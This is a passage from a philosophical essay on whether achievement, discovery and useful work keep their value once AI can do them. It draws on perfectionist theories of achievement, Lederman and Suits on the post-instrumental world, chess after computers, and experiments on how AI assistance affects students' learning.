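Bradford explains this value through perfectionism, a tradition going back to Aristotle which holds that it is good for people to develop and use the capacities most characteristic of human beings. All perfectionists include reason among these capacities. Bradford adds the will, which people use almost all the time and use most when something is difficult. An achievement needs both, because doing something competently takes reason and doing something difficult takes will. She also thinks that using them together in one process is worth more than using each separately, so writing a hard proof would be better than solving an easy puzzle and then holding up a rock.

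A valuable product makes the whole achievement more valuable, but every achievement has value from the exercise of will and reason, even if its product is worthless. That value is final value, since exercising will and reason is good whether or not it leads to anything else.

Von Kriegstein points out that Bradford assumes perfectionism instead of arguing for it. Her theory gives readers who think that only pleasant experiences are good for people no reason to care about the translator's eight months, beyond the translator's own enjoyment. Even perfectionists may hesitate over Bradford's view of the will. They might agree that a will that chooses what is right is valuable, but Bradford means something closer to Nietzsche's will to power, a drive to meet resistance and overcome it.

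### One report, made three ways

Suppose an analyst owes a town council a report on whether to close its swimming pool. Suppose also that she could produce it in any of three ways, and that the report would be equally good each time.

In the first, she works alone for three weeks. She reads the accounts, notices that the attendance figures leave out school classes, writes a draft that recommends closure, finds that she no longer believes it and starts again. She easily meets both of Bradford's conditions and could tell the council where any number came from. She also spends some of the time retyping tables, which is tedious but well below any plausible cut-off for intense effort, so a spreadsheet would have saved her time without lessening her achievement.

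In the second case, she writes a draft, asks an AI model to criticise it, and learns that her savings estimate ignores redundancy payments. She recalculates and finds that the argument for closure fails. She did not have to find the mistake herself, but she did have to work out what followed from it. If she keeps getting criticism, she may work harder than she would have alone. Her competence depends on how she handles the suggestions. If she thinks each one through, she understands the final report as well as the first analyst did, and possibly better. But if she accepts forty rewrites because they sound right, the report will contain passages she could not defend.

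In *On the virtues of effort*, the philosopher Edwin Mares draws a similar line. His test is whether the ideas in a work belong to its human author, though he admits that ideas and presentation can be hard to separate. Mares photographs birds as a hobby, and once stood in a puddle for nearly an hour waiting for an owl to open its eyes. A friend remarked that an image generator could have made much the same picture. Mares does use AI to sharpen his photographs and reduce noise, but he still has to go out and take them.

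In the third case, the analyst uploads the accounts, types one sentence and sends the council what comes back. This takes almost no effort, so it can't be an achievement on Bradford's theory. It may still be competent. If the model is reliable and she knows it, she has the belief that counts most, that her request will lead to a good report, but very few of the others. Like Rudy, she has competently obtained a report without competently working out what the town should do about its pool. She does better still on von Kriegstein's test, because her action made success likely and she took it for that reason. More reliable models therefore make a good result from a single prompt less a matter of luck, without making it more of an achievement.

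Von Kriegstein (2017) also raises a problem for the first method, arguing in *Effort and Achievement* that effort doesn't enhance an achievement if the person believes the effort makes no difference to the chance of success. If the analyst who works alone knows that one prompt would have given the council an equally good report, and all she wants is for the council to have a good report, she should regard most of her three weeks' work as wasted, and that work adds nothing to her achievement. But if she wants to work out for herself what the town should do, the effort is necessary. So when AI could produce an equally good result, how much someone achieves may depend on whether she has made doing the work part of her goal. Bernard Suits thought something similar happens when people play games.

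### The achievement gap

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo. He retired in 2019, saying that he could not be at the top even if he became number one. In 2021 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm used his retirement to introduce their argument that automation creates "achievement gaps", areas where people could once achieve something through their work but no longer can.

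Danaher and Nyholm adapted Bradford's theory to the workplace. They proposed that how much a worker achieves depends on how valuable the output of her tasks is, how far she caused it other than by luck, how much effort, time and stress she committed to it, and whether she did so voluntarily. If a machine takes over the whole job, she loses that source of achievement. They were more interested in people who keep their jobs and work alongside machines. Some maintain the machines, which Danaher and Nyholm compare to being a touring musician's road crew. Others carry out a machine's plans, like warehouse workers who follow a route that an algorithm has chosen. Both groups contribute to something valuable, but their own part in it has shrunk.

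People who direct the machines keep the most of the achievement, though they tend to be few. Even they may lose some of it when a system works in ways they can't follow. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not think of the moves their program played.

The analyst could lose this even if her employer kept her on full salary to send prompts and fix formatting, and the council got reports as good as before. She might be busier, but more effort on less valuable tasks would not make up for the loss. Danaher and Nyholm suggest responses such as giving workers more autonomy, leaving them a distinctive part of the product (hand carving on factory furniture, for instance), valuing what a team achieves together, and helping people achieve things outside work.

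The word "gap" comes from debates about responsibility, where a gap exists if a machine does harm and it seems right to blame someone, but nobody is an appropriate person to blame. Critics have replied that achievement has no such gap, because if a machine did all the work, it no longer seems right to praise any person for it. This seems correct, but the analyst's complaint is that she has lost the chance to do something difficult, and that loss remains even if nobody is owed praise.

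In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Lucas Scripter separates two claims that the original argument combines. The weak claim is that automation may produce some achievement gaps, and the strong claim is that it may leave people with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. The weak claim is hard to deny, since a few cases like the analyst's are enough to support it. The strong claim depends on what else people find to do, including work that the same machines make possible. For example, an amateur historian may use an AI model that reads old handwriting to finish a book she could not have written without it. Danaher and Nyholm's cases do not establish how common people like her will be compared with people like the analyst.

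### Credit and blame

Danaher and Nyholm also co-wrote a 2023 paper, led by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp, which proposed that people who use generative AI to produce something good deserve less credit than if they had done the work themselves, but can still deserve full blame if they use it to produce something harmful or careless.

The single-prompt report shows how this could be so, because credit for an achievement requires doing something difficult well, while a person can be blamed for negligence just for skipping an easy precaution. If the report is excellent, the analyst deserves little credit, because she did nothing difficult and understood little of what went into it. But if the model invented an attendance figure and the council closed the pool because of it, she can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't write that page, since she signed the report and could have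 checked the figure against the accounts.

Effort seems to be the wrong measure of how good an excuse is. *On Being Difficult* (von Kriegstein 2019) describes a dying boy whose parents each promise to grant him a wish. He asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. Both fail. The father's task would have taken more effort, but the mother has the better excuse, because she could have tried her best and still failed. Checking a figure against the accounts is like chopping down the tree, dull but almost certain to succeed, so the analyst has no excuse. She would have a better one if the model had made an error that a careful expert would probably have missed. Bradford is sceptical that difficulty reduces responsibility at all, and on her view the analyst could not appeal to it in either case.

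This asymmetry between credit and blame is older than AI. A minister who reads out a ghostwritten speech gets little credit for its prose but all the blame if it insults someone. The speechwriter can take credit for the prose, but there may be nobody in particular to take credit for a machine-written report. The asymmetry also varies in degree. An analyst who used an AI model as a critic and thought hard about every objection can claim nearly as much credit as one who worked alone. In the Harvard Gazette interviews, Zoë Johnson King is untroubled by the trade-off. She says that outsourcing some tasks frees people's limited time and attention for better uses, but that they have to accept they may deserve less credit for the results.

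### Objections to valuing difficulty

Digging a hole and filling it in again is difficult but seems worthless. Bradford's theory doesn't exclude it as an achievement, because the product can be worth nothing and the digger may know exactly what he is doing. She discusses a similar case, washing all one's clothes by hand on a washboard, and replies that people choose things like this all the time. They bake bread and brew beer when better bread and beer are easy to buy, and what people do in their leisure shows what they think is worth doing for its own sake. There is still usually a reason not to use the washboard, because almost everyone has more valuable achievements to pursue.

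Hobbies support her view less than she suggests, because home brewers also enjoy the smell, the company and the beer, and hardly anyone takes up refilling holes. Von Kriegstein has a better explanation of what refilling a hole lacks. He distinguishes hard tasks, which take a lot of effort, from difficult ones, which people would probably fail at. Carrying boxes down the stairs takes intense effort, but people would not normally call it difficult, because almost anyone who keeps going will succeed. Refilling a hole is also only hard, but translating a novel well is both hard and difficult, so someone can find the hole pointless and still think the translation is worth a great deal as an achievement.

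A related objection concerns needless difficulty. Danaher, in *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), imagines a scientist who ignores all earlier research, refuses all funding, and cures cancer years later than she could have. It seems perverse to admire her more for this. Bradford accepts that the extra difficulty adds some value to her achievement, but holds that the suffering of the patients who had to wait vastly outweighs it. Where nobody is waiting, as when a climber goes up without oxygen, people are much more willing to say that the harder way was the greater achievement. Von Kriegstein's rule about wasted effort gives a simpler answer, which is that overcoming the obstacles adds nothing to the scientist's achievement if she knows they do nothing to help her find a cure.

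The hardest cases for Bradford are people who succeed with ease. Her example is the violinist Jascha Heifetz effortlessly playing the notoriously difficult Paganini caprices. If they took Heifetz no effort, the performance was not difficult for him and so not an achievement for him. Bradford says that it was an achievement relative to talented violinists in general. Von Kriegstein replies that Heifetz was the one playing, so the performance was either his achievement or nobody's. Von Kriegstein had earlier held a view closer to Bradford's, suggesting that people who admire effortless success are admiring ability. Bradford could also say that the achievement lay in the years of practice. But Sukaina Hirji (2018) observes in *Not Always Worth the Effort* that a violinist who practised for months and then injured his wrist before the concert would have achieved less than one who went on to play.

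Hirji thinks the problem is the heavy reliance on the will, and adapts a story from Virginia Woolf to show it. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. Judith faces housework, ridicule and a forced marriage, and writes some middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If difficulty makes an achievement valuable, Judith's obstacles add to the value of hers. Hirji finds it more natural to say that they kept her from the achievement she was capable of. Some difficulties are part of writing poems, while others only get in the way. On Hirji's own account, an achievement is a competent process that tests the limit of any of a range of human capacities, including creative ones, and some of those capacities are fully used only when the product is good or the performance looks easy.

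Hirji's account is a better guide to AI than effort alone. A machine that did Judith's housework and found her books would have removed much of the difficulty she faced and let her achieve more, whereas one that wrote the sonnets would have taken away the work that used her gifts. The translator's case also holds on this account, since she uses her gifts in choosing the words.

Directing AI may itself be a difficult skill, so achievement might shift to that skill rather than disappear. Danaher partly concedes a similar point about mathematics. As a student he solved problems by brute force while a friend found short, elegant solutions, and he thought the friend had achieved more, perhaps because finding the easier way was harder. When Ethan Mollick had a model rebuild Auden's literature course, someone had to notice that the first version was joyless. Someone who gets good work out of a dozen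 unreliable systems can meet both of Bradford's conditions for achievement.

But directing a model is a different achievement from doing the work yourself, much as running a restaurant differs from cooking. It may suit people who never cared about doing the work themselves and do nothing for those who did. It may also be short-lived, because developers are trying to make models that need less direction. When the model's output is as good as a person's, the editor runs the novel through it overnight, and no one needs to exercise any skill.

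### Whose reason it is

Bradford's theory gives the translator a reason to translate some novels herself even if a machine can translate them too, because what matters is how she uses her own will and judgment, not whether she does better than something else. On this theory, Lee's victories were as great after AlphaGo as before. He lost the standing of being the best, which is a different good. Bradford says that obligations to other people, to one's job and to oneself are often stronger than this reason, and nobody has time to do every hard thing personally. Someone who cares about translating and not at all about accounts can give the accounts to a machine without hesitation.

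Achievement is good for the person who achieves. Simon Keller, whom von Kriegstein quotes, says that the more effort a goal requires of someone, the better off that person is for reaching it. The council doesn't get a better report because the analyst struggled with it, so her achievement gives the council no reason of its own to prefer the slower method. If the editor uses a model for the Portuguese novel, the translator loses a commission and a good opportunity to achieve something, but she may still translate the novel at home. Similarly, a person who takes the cable car up a mountain doesn't wrong the people who walk. The translator has a complaint against the editor only if somebody owed her that opportunity, and nothing in the theory of achievement establishes that.

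## Whether work keeps its value when nobody needs it

If the translator spends eight months on a novel that readers already have in English, her work is as difficult as before, and on Bradford's theory it can still be an achievement. But many people would feel that it had lost something, because she won't be the first to put the book into English and no reader is waiting for her version. Philosophers call a world in which machines meet every important need better than people can "post-instrumental". Such a world raises the question of how much of the value of work depended on being first or being needed.

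### Being first

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026) that since ChatGPT appeared, he has had fits of dread at the thought that everyone might lose their job. He sets aside when this might happen and whether AI might kill people or leave them poor. He asks whether human life would lose something irreparable even if everything went well.

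Lederman grew up admiring scientists and polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogs. Robert Falcon Scott, whose motor sledges had failed, arrived on foot a month later, wrote that he had come "without the reward of priority", and died on the way back. By 1926 Amundsen was flying over the North Pole in an airship, and the age of polar heroes was over. Lederman fears that the age of human discovery in general could end too. Nobody can be first to find what someone has already found, so worthwhile discoveries are scarce, and machines may use them up. If making a discovery is good in its own right, people would then lose that good for ever.

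Lederman says part of him would like this argument to work, but he now rejects it. If historians learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because his discovery saved people and the alien's did not. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding or the solved problem.

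I think the example proves less than it seems to, because the alien takes little away from Fleming. He still found penicillin without anyone telling him about it, and he still gave medicine something it lacked. A researcher loses more when an AI model solves a problem first, because anyone can then read the answer. If the researcher solves it a year later, they tell people nothing they couldn't already have known. So Lederman is probably right that priority is worth little by itself, but the things that normally come with it may be worth a lot. On the way back from the Pole, Scott's party hauled about 16 kilograms of rock, including fossils that later helped geologists argue that the southern continents were once joined. The fossils would have been no more useful if Scott had beaten Amundsen.

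Lederman admits that his argument doesn't console him. His profession trained him to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it, and he sympathises with Lee Sedol, who gave up professional Go after losing to a machine. He suspects that he and Lee are "out of date models" whose values a later culture will rightly revise. People in that culture could still want to understand things that machines found first, and they would still have to make up their own minds about philosophical arguments.

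### Being needed

Lederman thinks that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, is good in itself, unlike priority. He takes the point from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the manager of a robot factory promises an end to poverty and drudgery, and his engineer replies that there was "something good in service". Lederman agrees with the engineer that the end of needed work would be a real loss, but he doesn't think the loss would be too great for anything else to make up for.

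The end of Karl Marx's *Comments on James Mill*, from notebooks of 1844 that were first published in full in 1932, describes what would be lost. Marx supposes that people had "carried out production as human beings" and describes what each would get from it. If the translator were one of them, she would express herself in the work and recognise her own character in the finished book. When a reader enjoyed it, she would enjoy having met another person's need. She would also know that the reader thought of her as someone who had supplied what was missing from his own life. Since reading is part of how he lives, her work would have helped to make that part of his life possible, which Marx regards as confirming her communal nature. The reader makes things for other people too, so the relation runs both ways, and the products are "so many mirrors" in which people see what they are.

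If everyone reads the machine's version, a translator working at home keeps the pleasure of expressing herself but loses the work's other rewards, which depend on having a reader. Her fee and her free time don't replace them. Lederman reads Marx as implying that people could never fully realise their nature without work that is needed.

Marx was describing work as it might be, though. Under private property, he says, people produce only to get something in exchange, treat each other's needs as a source of power, and come to hate their own activity. He writes, "My work is not my life." On this view, a translator who works mainly for the fee has less of the good kind of recognition to lose than she may think. Marx's account also requires her work to satisfy somebody's need, but it doesn't require her to be irreplaceable. Her work satisfies a need whenever someone reads her version, even if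 a machine could have written another, just as a host feeds her guests even when there is a restaurant next door. The editor breaks her relation to the reader by deciding to publish the machine's text instead.

### The case against work

John Danaher would welcome the loss of most jobs. His *Automation and Utopia* argues that work, which he defines as any activity people do for pay or in the hope of pay, is bad for most people most of the time. His essay *The Case Against Work*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, attributes this to labour markets rather than to the nature of work. In most developed countries, he argues, these markets have settled into a pattern that is very bad for many people and getting worse, even though each worker and employer may be acting sensibly.

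Danaher's main complaint is about employers' power over workers. Employers can search their bags, test them for drugs and change their hours at short notice, and the insurer Aetna paid staff a bonus if they could prove they slept enough. Quitting gives little protection to someone who has to find another job on similar terms. Companies have also outsourced functions such as payroll and security, so more workers have short contracts and bear costs that employers used to bear. Finally, work occupies people's minds in their free time. Danaher's contract specifies 37.5 hours a week, but there is always another paper to read, and he feels guilty when he isn't reading it. His students choose hobbies that will look good to employers.

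These complaints are all about the terms on which people work. They don't show that anything is wrong with translating novels, or with doing so for readers. Danaher and the young Marx are therefore closer than they look, since both object to what employment does to an activity. Someone could accept everything in Danaher's essay and still want the translator to have both an independent income and her readers. The popular protests against work that Lederman describes also came largely from people outside intellectual work. Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China, started the "lying flat" movement in 2021 after failing to find a job that left him any time to himself, and the American forum r/antiwork supported strikers at Kellogg's. Intellectual workers, on the whole, probably have more to lose from the end of their jobs.

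Lederman's reply to the pessimists is harsher. He calls it a strange narcissism to mourn the end of other people's suffering and disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. That seems right about medicine. A doctor who hoped that malaria would persist so that she could go on treating it would have the wrong priorities. But the charge gets weaker as waiting for a human does less harm. If the press keeps its translator, its readers get the novel eight months later, and the translator can want to keep the work without wishing anyone harm.

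### Grief without regret

Lederman considers William Shanks as an example of a loss that is real but worth bearing. Shanks published π to 707 decimal places in 1873, but he had made a mistake at about the 527th, so almost 200 of the digits were wrong. He also spent years on the reciprocals of prime numbers. One divided by seven is 0.142857142857..., which repeats every six digits, and Shanks worked out the length of the repeating block for every prime up to 110,000, calculating in the morning and checking in the afternoon. By the 1940s a machine could have calculated these lengths in a day.

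Lederman is sad about Shanks but feels no grief for calculation by hand. He finds a closer parallel in Val Camonica, an Italian Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. Chestnuts were once a staple there, so the local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried ones and several kinds of porridge. The dialects are dying out, and Lederman thinks it reasonable to grieve for them. But the young don't wish that anyone had to stay and speak them, and the old don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects the end of needed work to be a similar loss. It would hurt people like him, who have built their identity on their jobs, but the world would be better overall because it would have more room for family and friends, better art than any human has made, and travel as far as Mars.

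The people of Val Camonica changed their lives over several decades and got the benefits themselves. Lederman worries that AI could bring a century of change in five or ten years, and the people who lose their work may not be the ones who gain most. His view that the gains would outweigh the losses also rests more on examples than on argument. When the essay first appeared, on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, a reader named Jason Polak objected in the comments, without data, that most people can't find meaning in goals that are only games. Lederman replied, also without data, that academics are, if anything, worse than other people at getting meaning from hobbies, because they love their jobs so much.

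Lederman also expects a loss that has little to do with being first or being useful. He says he works in a backwater, but he feels part of humanity's joint effort to understand the world because he can follow enough of what the leading researchers do. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he fears that superintelligent machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. How much of this feeling is lost will depend on how well machines explain their results, which mathematicians are already arguing about.

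### Work as a game

The usual suggestion is that people in a world that didn't need their work would play games, an idea that comes from Bernard Suits. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue in which the idle insect of Aesop's fable defends his way of life, Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka explains the definition in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (2019). A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching that goal, so golfers may not carry the ball. Players accept the rules because they want the activity the rules make possible, so a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine is not playing.

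By this definition Shanks wasn't playing either, since he used the best method he had, but people who calculate π by hand for fun today are. The translator's eight months of work become a game once she could have the text overnight and refuses it because she wants to translate, even if her daily routine stays the same. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects" to "game", which he finds misleading because the definition also covers things people wouldn't think of as games. He includes Scott's and Amundsen's expeditions, but Scott took motor sledges south and hoped they would help, so he seems at least partly like the farmer.

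Suits thinks that the goal of work is a life in which nobody needs to work. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), he describes prudence as giving up something good only when that is necessary for something better, while trying to reduce such sacrifices to zero. If prudence ever succeeded completely, there would be no work left to do. In the Utopia at the end of *The Grasshopper*, machines supply whatever people wish for, but one inhabitant decides to build houses by carpentry anyway. Another would rather find scientific answers by experiment than look them up in the computers, according to the book's introduction, quoted in *According to the Map, We've Only Gone Four Inches*.

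In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Liam Mitchell points to a passage in which Suits's Utopia falls apart. Its inhabitants begin to think that lives spent only on games are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, and finally they ban the computers. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital tasks again. Suits describes this as a delusion. But a defender of human work could take it as evidence about what people want, since the inhabitants had tried a life of games and preferred one in which their work seemed to be needed. Mitchell has puzzled over the chapter a dozen times and isn't sure what Suits meant by it.

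### What a game leaves out

In *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka argues that playing games is one good among several, whereas Suits thought it was the highest good. Good games are difficult, and Hurka thinks that difficult activities are good as such. Bradford measures difficulty by effort, but Hurka looks at how the parts of an activity fit together. Suppose someone reaches a goal through two intermediate goals, each of which takes two smaller steps. Hurka counts one point for each of these seven successes, plus one for every other success that served as a means to it. The four small steps get 1 point each, the intermediate goals 3 each and the final goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would get only 7. Hurka counts it as a further good when someone plays for the sake of the difficulty, because that person loves a good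 thing for the quality that makes it good.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the score doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the result, so a translation done at home gets as many points as one done for a press. Tasioulas objects that the main good in games is play, not achievement. On his view, a translator who worked through the novel at home without any sense of play would miss the main point of doing it as a game. *Games and the Good Life* argues that neither view is quite right.

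Hurka acknowledges that Suits's Utopia lacks the good of producing good things that wouldn't exist otherwise. He thinks a successful activity becomes better in itself, and not just more useful, when it produces something good, which is why Garry Kasparov deserves less admiration for his chess than Nelson Mandela does for helping to free a country. Suits's Utopians could go through every step of farming or medicine, but if food and cures were available at the push of a button, their work would not have the value of actually feeding or curing anyone.

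Taken literally, that condition is too strict. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, so biology would have had the idea without either one, and many researchers suspect that someone else would have found their result within a few years. All of them still gave people something they used. It seems enough that nobody else has supplied the good already. Research is especially vulnerable even under this weaker condition, because an answer needs to be found only once. A nurse is useful again tomorrow even if a robot could have done today's round, but once a model has found the cause of a disease and the result is published, nobody else can supply that answer.

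Research also makes an awkward game, because its goal isn't trivial. To play, the Utopian scientist has to avoid looking up the answer. That is easy for a crossword solver, who has no other use for the word. It is harder for someone who badly wants to know why a species died out, and it would be wrong for someone whose patients needed the answer. People sometimes delay an answer they care about when they read a detective novel, but that delay lasts a few evenings, while a scientist's would last a career.

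Authorship is less exposed to AI than work that depends on being the first to answer a question. A machine can write a better novel than yours without having written yours. But the author may lose readers, who have limited time to read. An author who kept writing without readers would keep Hurka's 17 points and lose most of what Marx described.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) applies the same reasoning to what people do outside their jobs. If a pill could keep you as fit as running does, you would have one less reason to run. Lederman was struck by Bostrom's suggestion that if a robot were more patient than you and taught your child better, insisting on doing it yourself would be selfish. Lederman isn't convinced, because many of the needs that family members meet for one another are small, and the good of helping each other might outweigh the harm of doing it a little worse. Bostrom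 thinks people would still have some purposes, including ones that come from other people's wishes. If a friend wants a poem that you wrote without help, and you care about what she wants, no machine can write it for you. Authorship could keep mattering to others in this way even in a world full of better poems, but only if they want that particular author to have written, which the translator can't bring about by wishing.

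Philosophers have also complained that Suits never says what the games of Utopia would be like. In a 2018 post on his blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, Danaher discusses Christopher Yorke's argument that this makes Suits's ideal unintelligible, because nobody can design games that nobody can describe. People have, however, kept playing at least one real game since machines became better at it than they are.

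### Chess after computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, but people still play. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had 100 million registered members in December 2022 and announced in early 2026 that it had 250 million, in *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*. Registrations include people who tried the site once, so the number of games is a better measure of how much people play. The site hosted 23,035,551 games between two humans on 17 February 2026, according to *State of Chess* (2026).

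People also watch other people play chess. Sherwood News reported in about 2024 that the chess commentator Levy Rozman had 5 million YouTube subscribers and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2.3 million, and that an online tour in 2023 had offered $2 million in prizes. These viewers could watch two programs play better chess, but most evidently prefer to see what a person does under pressure, including the blunders.

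These figures show that an activity need not die once machines are better at it. They don't show that computers did chess no harm, since its popularity might have grown for other reasons, such as online play and streaming. Polak, the reader who objected to Lederman's essay, complained that computers have made the world championship duller because players now memorise so much technical preparation. He said some have turned to Fischer Random, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces, for the same reason. The figures also don't resolve Lee's complaint about Go, because he had wanted to be the best and would have taken no comfort in millions of other people still enjoying the game.

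The success of chess also depends on keeping machines out. In June 2026 alone, Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules, including 18 belonging to players with official titles, and refunded 46 million rating points to people who had lost to offenders, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). The site can enforce these rules because both players agreed to them before playing. As Suits says, someone who breaks the rules of a game can't really win it. An editor who uses a model for a Portuguese novel isn't cheating, because the editor never agreed to such rules.

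A deeper reason to doubt that other intellectual work will follow chess is that nobody ever needed a checkmate. When Deep Blue won, it didn't replace any service that chess players provided, except perhaps showing what good chess looks like, and each player still needed someone to play against. In this sense chess players are more useful to one another than the translator is to readers who already have the book. By contrast, someone who consults a legal opinion or a drug trial usually wants the right answer and has no interest in watching anyone struggle towards it. Lederman hopes that people will come to value "the sport of understanding with our own brains", and notes that the Greeks ran races although they had horses. But the Greeks also stopped sending runners with messages when a rider was available and the road was good. A sport of understanding would similarly preserve the activity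 without its practical use.

The arts are probably somewhere in between, since some listeners care who made a song and others only want a good one. Schoolwork is closer to chess. A teacher who asks thirty students to write about the causes of the First World War doesn't need thirty accounts, and didn't need them before AI could write them.

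## Learning: the student's own work

In *Appreciate intelligence*, Izzy Barrett rejects the now common argument that if AI can write a school essay, writing essays was never worth much. As Barrett sets it out, if a machine can summarise the reading, then doing the reading was only inefficiency, and if it can write the essay, the student's labour was "a kind of pretence all along". The argument assumes that the finished text is what matters. That may be true of a newspaper column, but a teacher who sets a class an essay on the First World War reads the results, comments on them and hands them back, and most are thrown away by the summer.

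Barrett, a student at Exeter College, also points out that essays help students develop, as well as measuring what they know. People who ask what essays were measuring if a machine can write them assume that measurement is the only purpose. Their question has some force, since teachers can no longer learn much from an essay written at home about who understands the subject. Researchers can test how much writing essays helps the pupil.

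### What writing does for the writer

The best-known account is *Writing as a Mode of Learning* (1977), in which Janet Emig, an American scholar of how people learn to write, argued that writing suits learning in ways that talking, listening and reading do not. A writer has to come up with the words and also leaves a record of them, so she can reread a sentence and see that it is wrong. She works slowly enough to think ahead and to go back. Because her reader isn't there to ask questions, she has to spell out how one idea connects to the next. A pupil can say in class that alliances caused the First World War without explaining how, but in an essay she has to decide whether Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary started the war or only spread a war that would otherwise have stayed in the Balkans.

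Emig argued mainly from psychological theory, and later experiments support a more modest version of her claim. In 2020 Steve Graham, Sharlene Kiuhara and Meade MacKay pooled 56 experiments in which pupils wrote about science, social studies or mathematics. They found an average gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 62% of the others. That gain is worthwhile, but it falls well short of showing that learning to think is inextricable from learning to write. *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (Rogers, 2025) adopts that stronger view from earlier work.

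In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but make its results last longer. For example, in an experiment that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later the rereaders recalled more, 81% against 75%. A week later they recalled 42%, while the students who had tested themselves recalled 56%. Performance during practice is therefore a poor guide to learning. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can mostly overcome it and if doing so exercises the ability being learned, so retyping a bibliography doesn't qualify.

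Students may not notice when they learn less with AI. In a trial with 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, some studied two texts with a chatbot, some took notes, and some did both. Both groups that took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, but the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarise the trial in Stanford University's November 2026 review of the evidence on AI in education.

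### Taking the machine away

If Bjork is right, a tool that makes practice easier could improve students' work while reducing how much they learn from doing it. To find out, researchers let some people practise with AI and then test everyone without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. It ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version that used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. When the pupils then took an exam without any help,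 those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the textbook group. The tutor largely removed this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than the textbook group, so practice grades had become nearly useless as a sign of learning.

Adults learning at work may lose out in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 experienced programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution to both. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, it averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code.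 Screen recordings showed that those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may explain the gap.

The recordings also showed that people used the assistant in very different ways. Four had it write everything, finished in about 19 minutes and scored 39%. Four others kept asking it to repair code they didn't understand, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups are too small for the exact figures to mean much, and people who ask about concepts might learn more under any conditions.

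A larger set of experiments has the same problem of self-selection but gives better evidence of how people respond when help disappears. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that was removed without warning before the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which removed 26% of the unassisted group and only 3% of the assisted group, who could rely on the AI's answers. A second experiment, which used a pretest to avoid this imbalance, found a smaller gap in problems solved, 71% against 77%, and no reliable overall difference in skipping.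 The 61% of AI users who said they mostly asked for answers did worst, solving 65%. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Nobody's pay depended on getting the fractions right, so some people may have skipped problems because they saw no reason to work them out once the AI was gone.

Not every trial finds that using AI reduces learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half were allowed to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, that half scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though a gap that large would occur by chance about once in fifteen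 times if AI had made no difference. When both groups wrote a new essay without help, the students who had used AI wrote slightly better ones.

This result fits poorly with Emig's argument, because the students with AI had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They still spent nearly half their time writing, though, and the tests mostly measured knowledge. What students did with AI also seems to have mattered. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that about six in ten users had used the AI only for help, mostly by asking it to explain things, while about one in ten had it do the work for them. The second group's essays were better than those of students without AI by 1.5 standard deviations. A week later, writing unaided, the same students did no better than anyone else. There were only about six of them, so this is only weak evidence.

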